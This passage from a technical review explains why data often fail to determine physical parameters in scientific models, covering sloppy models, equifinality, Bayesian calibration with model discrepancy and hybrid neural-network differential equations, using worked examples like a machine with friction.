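One of the 17 models, by Brown and colleagues, describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. They fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points, and every parameter's 95 per cent interval spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model gave a tight prediction of how one protein's activity would change over time with a branch of the network blocked, and experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that to predict that protein's activity about as well from parameters measured one by one, experimenters would need to know all 24 of the parameters involved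 to within 25 per cent, because separate measurements have independent errors, which do not cancel. The prediction would be useless if just one rate constant were known only to within a factor of 1,000, and the same is true of most of the other 23 parameters.

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should concentrate on predictions rather than parameters. Some papers still follow this advice, including *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, which models iron in yeast. It says that all 17 models in the Gutenkunst study produced well-constrained and valid predictions. That overstates the evidence, because the study examined sensitivities in all 17 models but the uncertainty of predictions in only one.

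Eigenvalues depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues point out that changing the unit of one rate from hertz to kilohertz rescales its row and column of the matrix by a factor of 1,000. Gutenkunst and colleagues avoided this by using logarithms of the parameters. A model with a wide spread of eigenvalues can still be identifiable, because the data determine every parameter well if even the smallest eigenvalue is large enough.

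Transtrum and colleagues attribute the wide spread to the smoothness of the models' curves. A smooth curve that has to pass through a few points has little freedom left between them, so each further combination of parameters can change it less than the one before. Quinn and colleagues argue that new parameters in such a model usually cannot improve the fit much, so modellers can add them without harming the predictions. The variance of the parameters can therefore become very large while the variance of the predictions barely rises. This applies to predictions that resemble the data, not to cases like the one where the chemist removes a substance.

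### Equifinality

Hydrologists reached a similar conclusion. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) argues that for any reasonably complex environmental model, many parameter settings fit the data acceptably, and that these settings are widely scattered rather than close to a single best fit. Many model structures also fit acceptably, so the data may not distinguish between different accounts of how water moves through a catchment. Beven expects this because hydrologists add parameters to test ideas about more processes, often without collecting data to determine them. Rainfall and river flow are also measured with error, so even a perfect model would have the problem.

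Some of Beven's reasons concern what a parameter or variable refers to, rather than whether data can identify it. A model may calculate soil moisture as an average over a grid cell several metres wide, while a probe measures it over a few tens of centimetres. These are different quantities with the same name, so a precise field measurement may not be the right value to put into the model.

His method, GLUE, runs a model with many randomly chosen parameter settings, rejects those that fit unacceptably and weights the rest by how well they fit. Critics have mostly attacked this method rather than the observation behind it. Mantovan and Todini called it statistically incoherent. Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, replied that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE, suitable for modellers willing to make very strong assumptions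 about the errors. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012), in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al*, objected that GLUE's informal scores also rest on assumptions, but implicit ones that nobody can test or improve.

This objection has some force, because the choice of which fits to accept can create equifinality. In the example of the two decays, a standard 95 per cent interval for one parameter includes settings that raise the sum of squared errors by up to about 2 per cent. A modeller who accepts anything within 10 per cent of the best fit will get a wider range, and collecting more data will not shrink it.

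Beven argues in defence that standard intervals shrink too fast because they treat every error as measurement noise around a correct model. The example of the machine with friction supports this, since with 91 observations the true efficiency lay far outside the standard interval. But a looser rule would not have helped the engineer much, because she could not have known from the data how loose to make it. To accept the true efficiency, she would have had to tolerate a mean squared error about one and a half times that of the best fit.

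Clark and colleagues prefer to split a model into separate hypotheses, vary one process at a time with the rest fixed, and test each hypothesis against data chosen for the purpose. This seems the better way to learn what individual parameters are, but they acknowledge that only a few research catchments have the necessary data. In other catchments, Beven's observation still holds, whatever one thinks of GLUE.

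### Profile likelihood

The first step towards a remedy is to find out which parameters the data do not constrain. The Fisher matrix can mislead because it uses only the slopes at one parameter setting. A profile likelihood avoids this problem by recording the best fit at each fixed value of one parameter. Wieland and colleagues use it to test for non-identifiability. The 95 per cent interval contains the values of that parameter for which the sum of squared errors, divided by σ², stays within 3.84 of its minimum.

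For the two decays, suppose that the 200 measurements lie exactly on the true curve. The Fisher matrix gives an interval of 0.89 to 1.11 for the slower rate and 1.05 to 1.35 for the faster one. Both parameters have the same profile interval, 0.93 to 1.31, because their labels are interchangeable. The profile is zero at 1.0 and 1.2 and rises only to about 0.6 in between, so we can't conclude from these data that the two rates differ.

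A profile is calculated for a single model structure. van Aalst and colleagues recommend also collecting models with different structures that fit equally well, and reporting the range of their predictions for the quantity of interest. Disagreement among the models is strong evidence that the data do not determine the prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because models that share a mistake can give the same wrong answer. Neither method can determine a parameter that the data leave undetermined.

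### New experiments

A different kind of measurement often helps more than further measurements of the same kind. For example, a chemist who can isolate one of the two substances can measure its rate directly. In *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design*, Apgar and colleagues (2010) searched a large set of simulated experiments on the growth-factor model, with different doses and with genes switched off or overactive. They found five experiments that would together determine all 48 parameters to within 10 per cent, though none of the five would have been enough alone.

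Their calculation chose experiments using the true parameter values, which a real experimenter would not know. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, used the current estimates instead. Starting from one basic experiment, they needed six more to bring every uncertainty below 10 per cent. But each experiment measured all 32 molecular species at 100 time points, for a total of 22,400 measurements, compared with 68 in the original fit. A *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* attributes part of the improvement in the 2010 results to a much larger number of effective data points.

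More varied data can improve parameter estimates even when the amount of data stays the same. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) fitted a model that combined equations with a small neural network to simulated data from an oscillator. Splitting the same number of measurements between two starting conditions reduced the widest relative confidence interval from 881 to 278 per cent.

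All these simulations assumed that the equations, or the part of them that the modellers wrote down, were correct. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, dropped this assumption. They generated data from a more detailed version of the growth-factor model, with 70 parameters, and fitted the 48-parameter version to the five experiments that Apgar and colleagues had selected. A good fit would have had a sum of squared errors of about 7,000, in units of the noise variance, but the sum was never below 96,000. The calculated parameter uncertainties were still modest, at up to about 40 per cent, but the model could no longer make useful predictions.

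White and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data on how irradiated intestinal cells repair their DNA. When they went from 19 experiments to 35, chosen partly to determine the parameters better, the estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise. Unlike the original experiments, the new ones were sensitive to whatever the model left out. Experiments varied enough to determine every parameter are thus also more likely to expose what is missing. That helps in improving the model, but until it is improved, the newly precise parameter estimates may still be wrong, like the slope of the machine.

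### Fewer, effective parameters

The remaining option is to estimate fewer parameters. Transtrum and colleagues describe a method that finds the least-determined combination of parameters and changes the parameters along it until some reach an extreme, such as zero or infinity. At that limit, the model loses one parameter. They then refit the simpler model to the behaviour of the original and repeat.

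A textbook case shows what can happen to the meaning of the parameters. An enzyme E binds a substrate S at rate k_f, and the complex either falls apart at rate k_r or yields a product P at rate k_c. Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, let the model predict only the amount of product at three times. In one region of the parameter space, their method sends k_f and k_r to infinity together while their ratio K = k_r/k_f stays finite. The result is the Michaelis–Menten equation, which biochemists have used for about a century:

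rate of production = k_c·E₀·[S] / (K + [S])

Here E₀ is the total amount of enzyme. The data no longer have to determine two rates separately, and K still has a physical meaning, which is how readily the complex falls apart relative to how readily it forms. A chemist could measure K in an experiment without any product.

Reducing a model can also make its parameters harder to interpret. Transtrum and colleagues cut the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 12 while keeping its fit and its predictions. One of the 12 is a product of four of the original constants divided by three others. If the original model is right, this number has a true value, and the data can determine it. But it is not the rate of any one reaction, and it seems hard to understand without the formula. The formula is useful in practice because it shows how the number would change if a drug halved one of the seven constants.

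In the example of the two decays, reduction makes the rates equal and leaves 2·exp(−θt), with a best-fitting θ of about 1.09. This value is roughly the average of the two substances' rates. It describes the mixture well but would mislead anyone who took it for the rate of either substance.

An effective parameter can have a more secure meaning than the parameters it replaces. Transtrum and colleagues compare estimating every constant in a cell model to measuring all the properties of water molecules to predict a diffusion constant. One can measure the diffusion constant directly, and its meaning does not depend on having the right model of the molecules. But interpreting the product of constants in the reduced growth-factor model does depend on the original network being right.

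Which parameters remain in the reduced model also depends on what the modeller wants to predict. Transtrum and Qiu wanted to describe only how the cell adapts to a signal, so they reduced the same 48-parameter model to a single number, the ratio between how quickly the cell responds and how quickly it recovers. Predicting another output might require parameters they removed.

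## Adding a flexible correction to a physical model

A modeller may know that the physical equations are incomplete without knowing what is missing. One response is to keep the equations and add a flexible function fitted to the data. This can correct the predictions wherever there are data, but its effect on the physical parameters depends on what the modeller assumes about the function.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan framework

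Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed what has become one of the most widely used methods of this kind. It treats each observation as a sum of three parts:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here f is the physical model with parameters θ, ε is measurement noise, and δ is the model discrepancy, a function of the inputs that corrects for errors in f. The original version also multiplied f by an unknown constant, but according to Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration*, most later work sets this constant to one.

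The discrepancy has no fixed formula. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead give it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property, as Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, explain, is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The modeller chooses a mean, often zero, and a covariance function, which sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. A simple choice is

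covariance of δ(x) and δ(x′) = s²·exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ)

where s is the typical size of the correction and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which its values stay similar. Bayes' rule then combines this prior with the data to give a posterior distribution for θ and δ together.

Many physical models are too slow to run thousands of times, so the framework often includes a second Gaussian process, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. Collins and colleagues report that Gaussian processes remain among the most widely used approximations of this kind. They leave out neural networks because the networks' uncertainty estimates are not yet as reliable in many settings. If the approximation is also fitted to experimental data, it may move closer to reality and further from the physical model it should imitate. To prevent this, Wong, Storlie and Lee (2015), in *A Frequentist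 Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, fit it to the model runs alone. The machine with friction needs no approximation because its model is just the line y = βx.

### Why the data cannot determine θ

Wong and colleagues give a very short proof that θ is not identifiable. Write ζ(x) for the real output without noise, take any two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂, and define δ₁(x) = ζ(x) − f(x, θ₁) and δ₂(x) = ζ(x) − f(x, θ₂). Then

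f(x, θ₁) + δ₁(x) = ζ(x) = f(x, θ₂) + δ₂(x)

Both pairs imply the same distribution for every possible observation, so no amount of data could distinguish them. At an effort of 1.5, for example, the machine's real output is 0.907. An efficiency of 0.65 with a correction of −0.068 gives this output, and so does an efficiency of 0.535 with a correction of +0.104.

A Bayesian analysis still produces a posterior for θ, because the prior makes some corrections more probable than others. Sung and Tuo explain that if the modeller fixes the covariance function in advance, the most probable θ converges, as data accumulate, to the value that makes δ smallest, where the covariance function determines how the size of δ is measured. They say this dependence on the prior is generally hard to interpret.

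For the machine, we can work it out. With the covariance function above and efforts from 0 to 4, the size of a correction is

½[δ(0)² + δ(4)²] + ½∫[δ(x)²/ℓ + ℓ·δ′(x)²]dx

The prior therefore favours corrections that are small and change slowly. A correction has little slope only if β is near the average slope of the real curve, 0.542. With a length scale of 1, β converges to 0.554, and with a length scale of 4 it converges to 0.545. A smoother covariance function from the same family (Matérn, with smoothness 3/2) gives 0.537 for a length scale of 4. All three choices seem reasonable, but they give different efficiencies, and none gives 0.65.

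The same calculation shows that the posterior standard deviation of β is s/4.55, given unlimited data, a length scale of 1 and no prior preference among values of β. If the modeller expects corrections of about 0.2, the 95 per cent interval for β runs from 0.47 to 0.64 and just excludes the true value. If the modeller expects corrections of about 0.4, the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.73, which includes the true value but is too wide to be much use. More data would not narrow it.

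### The machine with a correction

These limits agree with the results in Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's 2014 paper, which added a Gaussian process to the machine's line. O'Hagan reports that the posterior for β became much broader and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but still missed the true value of 0.65. Li and Xiong give average estimates for the same method of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. The best-fitting line without a correction has a slope of about 0.566, which is closer to the true value.

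Prediction within the range of the data worked well. O'Hagan checked it at an effort of 1.5 and found that it improved with more data. The proof leads us to expect this, since every pair of θ and δ that reproduces reality gives the same prediction there. Sung and Tuo cite a proof by Tuo and Wu that the method's predictions converge to the real process, even though its parameter estimates may not converge to anything physical.

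Outside the data, the predictions depend on how the fit divides the output between the line and the correction. O'Hagan fitted the model to efforts up to 4 and predicted the output at 6. More data did not help, because none of it came from beyond 4. The prediction at 6 was still acceptable, but he notes that predictions get worse for larger efforts. This happens because the correction, a Gaussian process with mean zero, returns to zero far from the data, leaving only the fitted line. At an effort of 20, the real output is 6.5, while a line with a slope of 0.535 gives 10.7.

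For this machine, the true efficiency extrapolates worse than a value chosen only for fit, although better extrapolation is one reason for wanting the true value of a physical parameter. A line with the true efficiency predicts 13 at an effort of 20, which is even further from 6.5 than the fitted line's prediction. To extrapolate well, the engineer would need to know both the efficiency and how friction behaves at high efforts.

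Kennedy and O'Hagan did not present their method as a way to measure physical constants. They warned, as quoted by Sung and Tuo, that it is "dangerous" to interpret the calibrated values of θ as estimates of the true physical values. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only predictions between existing measurements, but an engineer who wants to know the efficiency needs a different approach.

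### Telling the model where friction matters

O'Hagan's remedy is to give the correction a more informative prior. The engineer knows that friction matters little at small efforts and more at large ones, so O'Hagan imposed four conditions:

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0

The correction is thus zero and flat at the origin and decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. For this version, Li and Xiong list average estimates of 0.641 with 31 observations and 0.638 with 61, so the error drops from more than 0.11 to about 0.01.

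The condition δ′(0) = 0 does the most to identify β. The slope of the real curve at the origin is β + δ′(0), so without this condition any value of β is possible, because δ′(0) can make up the difference. The condition forces β to equal the real slope at the origin, which is 0.65. O'Hagan defines the true efficiency as this slope, so the condition builds the parameter's meaning into the model. The quadratic model from earlier, y = βx + γx², has a similar constraint, because γx² is also zero and flat at the origin. Its estimate of β settled at 0.642.

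The two inequalities instead set lower bounds on β. Since δ′(0.5) is the real slope at 0.5 minus β, requiring it to be negative means β must exceed that slope, which is 0.619. An engineer with enough data to know the slope could therefore rule out both 0.535 and 0.566 as values of β, even without measurements near the origin. The inequality at 1.5 requires only that β exceed 0.562, so it adds little when data are plentiful, but it may help when noise obscures the slope at 0.5.

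These conditions come from knowledge about friction, not from the 31 or 61 observations. Li and Xiong object that they are strong quantitative conditions on the derivatives of an unknown function, which a modeller will often not have. O'Hagan similarly warns that the estimates will still be biased unless the real discrepancy is of the kind the prior describes. For instance, if the machine had static friction, so that small efforts produced no work, the condition δ′(0) = 0 would force β towards zero.

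The conditions also don't make extrapolation far from the data reliable. They don't constrain friction at an effort of 20, where the correction has again decayed to zero and a slope of 0.64 gives a prediction of 12.8. O'Hagan accepts that extrapolation needs good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

### Defining θ as the best fit

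Another way to make θ identifiable is to define it differently. Tuo and Wu, whose work Sung and Tuo review, define θ as the value that brings the physical model closest to reality over the range of inputs:

θ* = the θ that minimizes ∫[ζ(x) − f(x, θ)]²dx

Tuo and Wu call their method L2 calibration, after the mathematical name for this distance. It first smooths the data to estimate ζ, without using the physical model, and then chooses the θ that brings f closest to the smoothed curve. Ordinary least squares converges to the same value if the inputs are evenly spread, but Tuo and Wu showed that least squares is generally less precise unless the physical model is exact. Wong and colleagues define θ in almost the same way but estimate it more simply. They fit θ by least squares and then fit any flexible curve to the residuals, so the correction cannot influence θ.

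If θ* is unique, the discrepancy is too, since it is what remains after the best fit. But for the machine, θ* is the pseudo-true value from earlier, 0.566. The engineer gets good predictions within the range of the data and a parameter the data can determine, but that parameter is the same wrong efficiency she would have got from the line alone.

It also depends on how she runs the test. Wong and colleagues weight the inputs by how often the experimenter samples them, because the design should reflect which inputs she cares about. That makes sense for a tuning parameter, but if the parameter is an efficiency, two engineers who test the machine over different ranges are by definition measuring different quantities.

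The change of definition also changes what "discrepancy" means. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the mismatch that remains when the true parameters are known. For the machine, this is the work lost to friction. By contrast, the discrepancy left by the best fit is positive at low efforts and negative at high ones, and it doesn't correspond to any physical process.

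It is therefore worth checking which definition of "true" a comparison of methods uses. In Sung and Tuo's example with an artificial model, L2 calibration estimates θ as −0.184 and the Kennedy–O'Hagan method estimates it as −0.082. They judge the first closer to the true value of −0.179, but that value is true only in the sense that it fits best. The example supports L2 calibration for finding the best fit, but does not show how well either method finds a physical quantity.

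### An orthogonal discrepancy

L2 calibration has no immediate Bayesian version. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, supplies one by working out what the best-fit definition implies for δ. At the best fit, a small change in θ cannot reduce the squared distance, so the derivative of that distance is zero:

∫[∂f(x, θ)/∂θ]·δ(x)dx = 0

The discrepancy must therefore be orthogonal to the gradient of the physical model with respect to θ, so no small change in θ could reproduce any part of it. An ordinary Gaussian process prior does not impose this requirement and allows corrections that the definition rules out. Plumlee modifies the covariance function so that every correction it generates is orthogonal to the gradient.

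This makes the posterior much tighter. Plumlee tests the method on the falling ball from earlier, whose physical model leaves out air resistance. With the ordinary prior, posterior draws of the physical model's curve remain widely scattered even when the measurement noise is small. With the orthogonal prior, they concentrate around the closest curve the physical model can produce, as expected from precise data.

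For the machine, however, the orthogonal prior rules out the true efficiency if it imposes its condition exactly. The derivative of βx with respect to β is x, so the condition is ∫x·δ(x)dx = 0, and the correction must be positive at some efforts if it is negative at others. At the true efficiency, the correction is never positive, because friction only removes work, and the integral over efforts from 0 to 4 is −1.8. Only β = 0.566 satisfies the condition.

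The falling ball has the same problem. When both gravity and the initial velocity are unknown, a gravity of 6 and an initial velocity of −1.5 fit the first second better than the true values of 10 and −1. They give the right height after one second and also match the ball's velocity and acceleration better, because air resistance cuts the downward acceleration from 9.8 to about 1.6 within the second, and 6 is close to its average. A modeller who looked only at overall fit would therefore not notice the problem by checking more features of the motion.

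The best-fitting parameter value depends on how one measures fit. In another of Plumlee's examples, a line through the origin approximates a wavy curve. The best slope is about 3.6 if only the heights have to match and about 3.2 if the slopes count as well. Plumlee leaves the choice of measure to the user. He does not distinguish between physical and tuning parameters, and treats θ as an "artifact" of reality, the model and the chosen measure of fit.

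### Li and Xiong's proposal

Li and Xiong want to recover the parameter's physical value with less prior knowledge than O'Hagan's conditions require. They split the gap between model and reality into an intrinsic part α(x), which would remain at the true parameter value, and a part that comes from using the wrong value. They prove that the parameter is identifiable if the modeller specifies the integral of α over some range of inputs and a wrong parameter value would shift the model's average output over that range. With several parameters, the modeller needs one such condition for each.

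For the machine, the condition has a simple interpretation. If α integrates to zero over the whole range, then ∫ζ(x)dx = β∫x dx, so β is the total work divided by the total effort. This gives 0.574, hardly better than the best fit, because the work lost to friction does not average zero. If α integrates to zero only over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction is weak, β is 0.628. Li and Xiong apply the same conditions to the falling ball, with a known initial velocity, and get the following values:

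| What defines the parameter | Efficiency (true value 0.65) | Gravity (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit over the whole range | 0.566 | 7.41 |
| Intrinsic discrepancy averages zero over the whole range | 0.574 | 7.76 |
| Intrinsic discrepancy averages zero over the early part (efforts up to 1, or the first half-second) | 0.628 | 8.94 |
| Modeller supplies the true average of the intrinsic discrepancy | 0.650 | 10 |

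Each row of the table defines the parameter uniquely, and the data can determine its value. Only the last row gives the physical value, because the real discrepancy satisfies only that row's condition. A condition has to come from outside the data, and if it is false, the estimates converge to a wrong value, just as they do for a model without a correction.

The last row requires the most knowledge, because the modeller has to specify that the integral of the friction losses is 0.6035 to get an efficiency of 0.65. Someone who knew that could calculate the efficiency without a Gaussian process, by adding 0.6035 to the integral of the measured output and dividing by the integral of the effort. The third row is more realistic, since an engineer may well know that friction matters least at low efforts without knowing its size. O'Hagan's conditions use roughly the same knowledge, and this row's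 estimate is only slightly worse than his.

Using a narrow range of efforts makes the estimate less precise. Li and Xiong's simulations hardly show this because they add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, about a twentieth of that in O'Hagan's data. Seven of their 31 efforts lie between 0.2 and 1. With O'Hagan's noise, dividing the total work by the total effort at these seven points would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the bias that the narrower range removes. Li and Xiong's method also uses the other points and might do better, but they do not test it with this much noise.

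Measuring several outputs of the same system could replace some of these assumptions, and Sung and Tuo report that it can substantially improve identifiability. If the engineer could measure the friction losses separately, for example, she would know the discrepancy and could add the losses back to the work to get the true efficiency at any effort.

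## Neural networks inside physical equations

A Gaussian-process correction adjusts the output of a physical model. A neural network can also go inside the equations, replacing a process whose equations are unknown. The result is a hybrid model, which combines physical equations with a part learned from data. When the equations are differential equations, researchers call it a universal differential equation. The other terms keep their parameters, but whether those parameters still have physical meaning depends largely on whether the network can reproduce the effects of those terms.

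### Training both parts together

De Groote, Kikken and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, modelled a slider-crank, in which a motor turns a crank that pushes a slider back and forth. They knew the mechanics of the links but treated the force on the slider, from a spring and friction, as unknown. A network with 32 hidden units takes the slider's position and speed and returns a force. The equations of motion use this force to predict the motor's angle and speed one time step later. The training program compares this prediction with the measured angle and speed, while the force itself is not measured.

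Because the equations are differentiable, the program can calculate how the average squared error L responds to a small change in the slider's mass, just as it can for a weight in the network. It then adjusts the physical parameters p and the weights w together, many times over, with a small step size s:

new p = p − s·∂L/∂p

new w = w − s·∂L/∂w

This procedure doesn't set aside any data for estimating the physical parameters alone. If a wrong mass and a suitably wrong force predict the motion as well as the right mass and force, both pairs give the same L.

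The method worked fairly well on this machine. De Groote and colleagues started their estimates of the slider's mass, the inertia of the motor and crank, and a damping coefficient up to 50 per cent away from the expected values, and the estimates converged. They probably converged partly because the network did not receive the motor's torque as an input. At a given position and speed, a stronger torque produces a larger acceleration, by an amount that depends on the mass and inertia, and a network without the torque as an input cannot reproduce this. Some other combinations of physical parameters did not converge.

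De Groote and colleagues also checked the learned force by splitting it between two networks, one that received only the slider's position and another that also received its speed. When they removed the spring and repeated the experiment, the position-only force dropped towards zero, as it should. But they warn that in more complex systems the network can dominate the fit. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the network fits all the variation in the data and the scientific model goes unused.

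### How a parameter disappears

Suppose that x is the amount of a protein that promotes its own production. It decays at rate k, and a network learns the production rate U(x):

dx/dt = −kx + U(x)

Take any other decay rate k* and define U*(x) = U(x) + (k* − k)x. Then

−k*x + U*(x) = −k*x + U(x) + k*x − kx = −kx + U(x)

The two models give the same rate of change at every x, so they predict the same curve from every starting point. Perfect data would determine the difference between production and decay, but not either one alone. Wong and colleagues made the same argument about discrepancy functions.

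Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, fitted this model to simulated data. When they used the correct formula for the production rate, a Hill function (an S-shaped curve common in biology), the data determined the decay rate well, even though the formula's three parameters were unknown. When they replaced the formula with a neural network, the model fitted equally well over a broad range of decay rates.

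A parameter that multiplies the learned part can disappear in the same way. Ecologists often describe how the respiration R of an ecosystem depends on temperature T by

R = R_b·Q10^((T − T_ref)/10)

Here R_b is the base rate at a reference temperature T_ref, and Q10 is the factor by which respiration rises for every 10 degrees of warming. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, show what happens if a network learns R_b and receives temperature as one of its inputs. For any positive number c,

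R = [R_b·c^((T − T_ref)/10)]·(Q10/c)^((T − T_ref)/10)

If the true Q10 is 1.5 and c is 1.25, the second factor has a Q10 of 1.2, and the network can learn the expression in square brackets as its base rate. At 20 degrees above the reference temperature, the true model multiplies its base rate by 1.5² = 2.25. The other model multiplies its base rate by 1.2² = 1.44, but that base rate is 1.25² = 1.5625 times the true one, so respiration is again 2.25 times the true base rate. The fit is the same at every temperature, but someone reading the parameter would conclude that 10 degrees of warming raises respiration by 20 per cent rather than 50.

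Training still returns a single value for Q10, but that value depends on the starting point, the network's design and the early steps of training. Cohrs and colleagues simulated data with a true Q10 of 1.5 and started training from values close to 1.5, yet the estimates averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 and stayed widely scattered however much data the researchers used. A modeller who trained the model only once could easily mistake the result for a measurement.

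The same ambiguity can affect quantities other than parameters. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) describes a hybrid model of water and carbon. Its data include total evaporation but not the separate amounts from plants, soil and wet leaves, so different splits can fit the data equally well.

### Assumptions that protect a parameter

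The simplest protection is to leave the relevant input out of the network. If R_b is allowed to depend on the season but not on temperature, it cannot absorb c^((T − T_ref)/10), provided that temperature varies within a season. When Cohrs and colleagues left temperature out of the network's inputs, the Q10 estimated by joint training approached the true value as the amount of data grew. But if the true base rate does depend on temperature, the estimated Q10 will include that dependence.

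A learned function may also act on a different variable from the one the parameter multiplies. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, analyse two substances that promote each other's production:

dx/dt = f(y) − kx

dy/dt = x − ky

Suppose that an experimenter measures only y. Differentiating the second equation and using it to eliminate x gives

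y″ = f(y) − k²y − 2k·y′

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of y. The unknown f can absorb the term k²y, but not 2k·y′, because y can pass through the same value at different speeds. The dependence on speed therefore determines k, and then f follows.

This protection is easy to lose. If the substances decay at different rates a and b, measurements of y determine only the sum a + b. Measuring x instead determines both rates and f, provided f has no flat regions and is not a straight line. Knowing the starting amounts of both substances would also solve the problem.

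Another possibility is to constrain the function's value at some point. In a predator–prey model, prey might grow at rate αx and lose f(x, y) to predators, where x and y are the numbers of prey and predators. Loman and colleagues require f to be zero when either species is absent. The function then can't compensate for a change in α, because it would have to be nonzero even with no predators. This resembles O'Hagan's requirement that the correction for friction vanish at zero effort. The constraint should help most when some of the data come from times with few predators.

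For the protein, a modeller may know only the general shape of the production curve. Loman and Baker show that k can be determined if U is known to level off at high x, because U* contains an extra straight line that never levels off. But the data must include the range where the curve has levelled off. Otherwise, a wrong curve can follow U* across the observed range and flatten out beyond it.

To see how much weaker knowledge achieves, take an invented example with k = 0.8 and U(x) = 2x²/(1 + x²). A run that starts just above x = 0.5 climbs towards 2. A second run starts at 5 and falls towards 2. With perfect data, the decay rates that remain possible are:

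| What the modeller knows about production | First run only | Both runs |
|---|---|---|
| It is never negative | 0 or more | 0.42 or more |
| It is never negative and never falls as x rises | 0.48 or more | 0.77 or more |
| It also never exceeds 2 | 0.48 to 1.00 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

The bounds are much more informative when the data cover a wide range. More measurements from the first run would not narrow any of these intervals.

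Modellers can build such knowledge into a network. Loman and Baker make a function increasing by allowing only positive weights and increasing activation functions, and bound it by rescaling an output that always lies between 0 and 1. They tested this on a chain of four substances, each of which suppresses production of the next, with measurements of only the last. An unconstrained network predicted the other three substances poorly. A network constrained to decrease and stay within the true bounds determined the decay rate better than the correct formula with unknown parameters. That comparison favours the network, because Loman and Baker gave the true bounds to it but not to the formula.

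### How much identifiability is lost

Loman and Baker distinguish parametric identifiability, which concerns the physical parameters, from functional identifiability, which concerns the learned function. They do not ask whether the data determine the weights, because different weights can produce the same function. They check the physical parameters with profile likelihoods, refitting the network along with the other parameters. To check a function, they train 100 to 200 networks from different random starting points and compare the curves that fit well. If the curves differ, the data do not determine the function. If they agree, the network or the training method may still have missed other functions that fit the data.

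They compared networks with formulas in several models and found that adding a learned function often, but not always, has a limited effect on how well the data determine the physical parameters. All their data are simulated, and none of their networks has more than 12 hidden units.

In the pair of mutually promoting substances, replacing the formula with a network made little difference, much less than measuring both substances instead of one. In a three-substance network called a feedforward loop, the shared decay rate stayed well determined even when networks replaced both unknown functions. But in a model of an insect population, the data determined the egg-laying rate far less well when a network, rather than a formula, described how the death rate of larvae depends on crowding. This is probably because a higher death rate can remove the extra larvae that more eggs produce.

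The theory in the 2026 paper by Loman and colleagues seems much less encouraging. They consider models in which every equation adds an unknown function of all the variables to a known term with at least one unknown parameter. If the experimenter observes every variable, the data determine only the total rate of change of each one. Without extra conditions on the unknown functions, the hybrid model is then equivalent to a neural ordinary differential equation, which learns the entire right-hand side from data. Writing down the physical terms therefore does not help determine their parameters.

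The two papers agree on the models they share. The theory rules out recovering the decay rate for a class of models that includes the single protein, and the simulations failed to recover it. For the two substances that promote each other, the theory proves that the rate is identifiable, and the simulations recovered it when the data were good enough. The insect model shows that a structurally identifiable parameter can still be poorly determined in practice.

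The feedforward loop is weaker evidence that neural networks do little harm. Its equation dx/dt = 1 − kx contains no learned function, and Loman and Baker measured x, so those measurements alone determine k, whatever the neural networks learn elsewhere. Reaction networks are also relatively favourable cases, because the same reaction frequently removes one substance and creates another, so its unknown rate appears in two equations. "Often" therefore describes a handful of models with helpful structures, and it would be unwise to expect the same result when a neural network is added to every equation.

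In one of Loman and Baker's examples, the larger class gives a better parameter estimate. They simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate was not proportional to the number of infected people, and recorded only the number infected. A standard model that assumed proportionality fitted the data closely, but its narrow interval for the recovery rate was centred on the wrong value. A model that used a neural network to learn the infection rate gave an interval consistent with the true recovery rate and only slightly wider than the one from the correct formula. The standard model's error was small, but its estimate was overconfident, like the estimate of the machine's efficiency, and adding the network corrected this.

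Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto try to limit the loss by choosing a smaller network. Unlike Loman and Baker, they calculate confidence intervals for the weights as well as the physical parameters, and use these intervals to choose the architecture. In their hybrid oscillator, deleting small, poorly determined weights reduced the widest relative interval from 278 to 84 per cent. In a fully learned version of the oscillator, a network with 32 parameters predicted a new run with an error of about 4 per cent, compared with 12 to 14 per cent for a network with 1,362. The two networks had different training procedures, so size may not explain all of the difference in error. A small network also does not help determine the protein's decay rate if it can still produce a nearly straight line over the range of the data.

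### Penalising what the physics can explain

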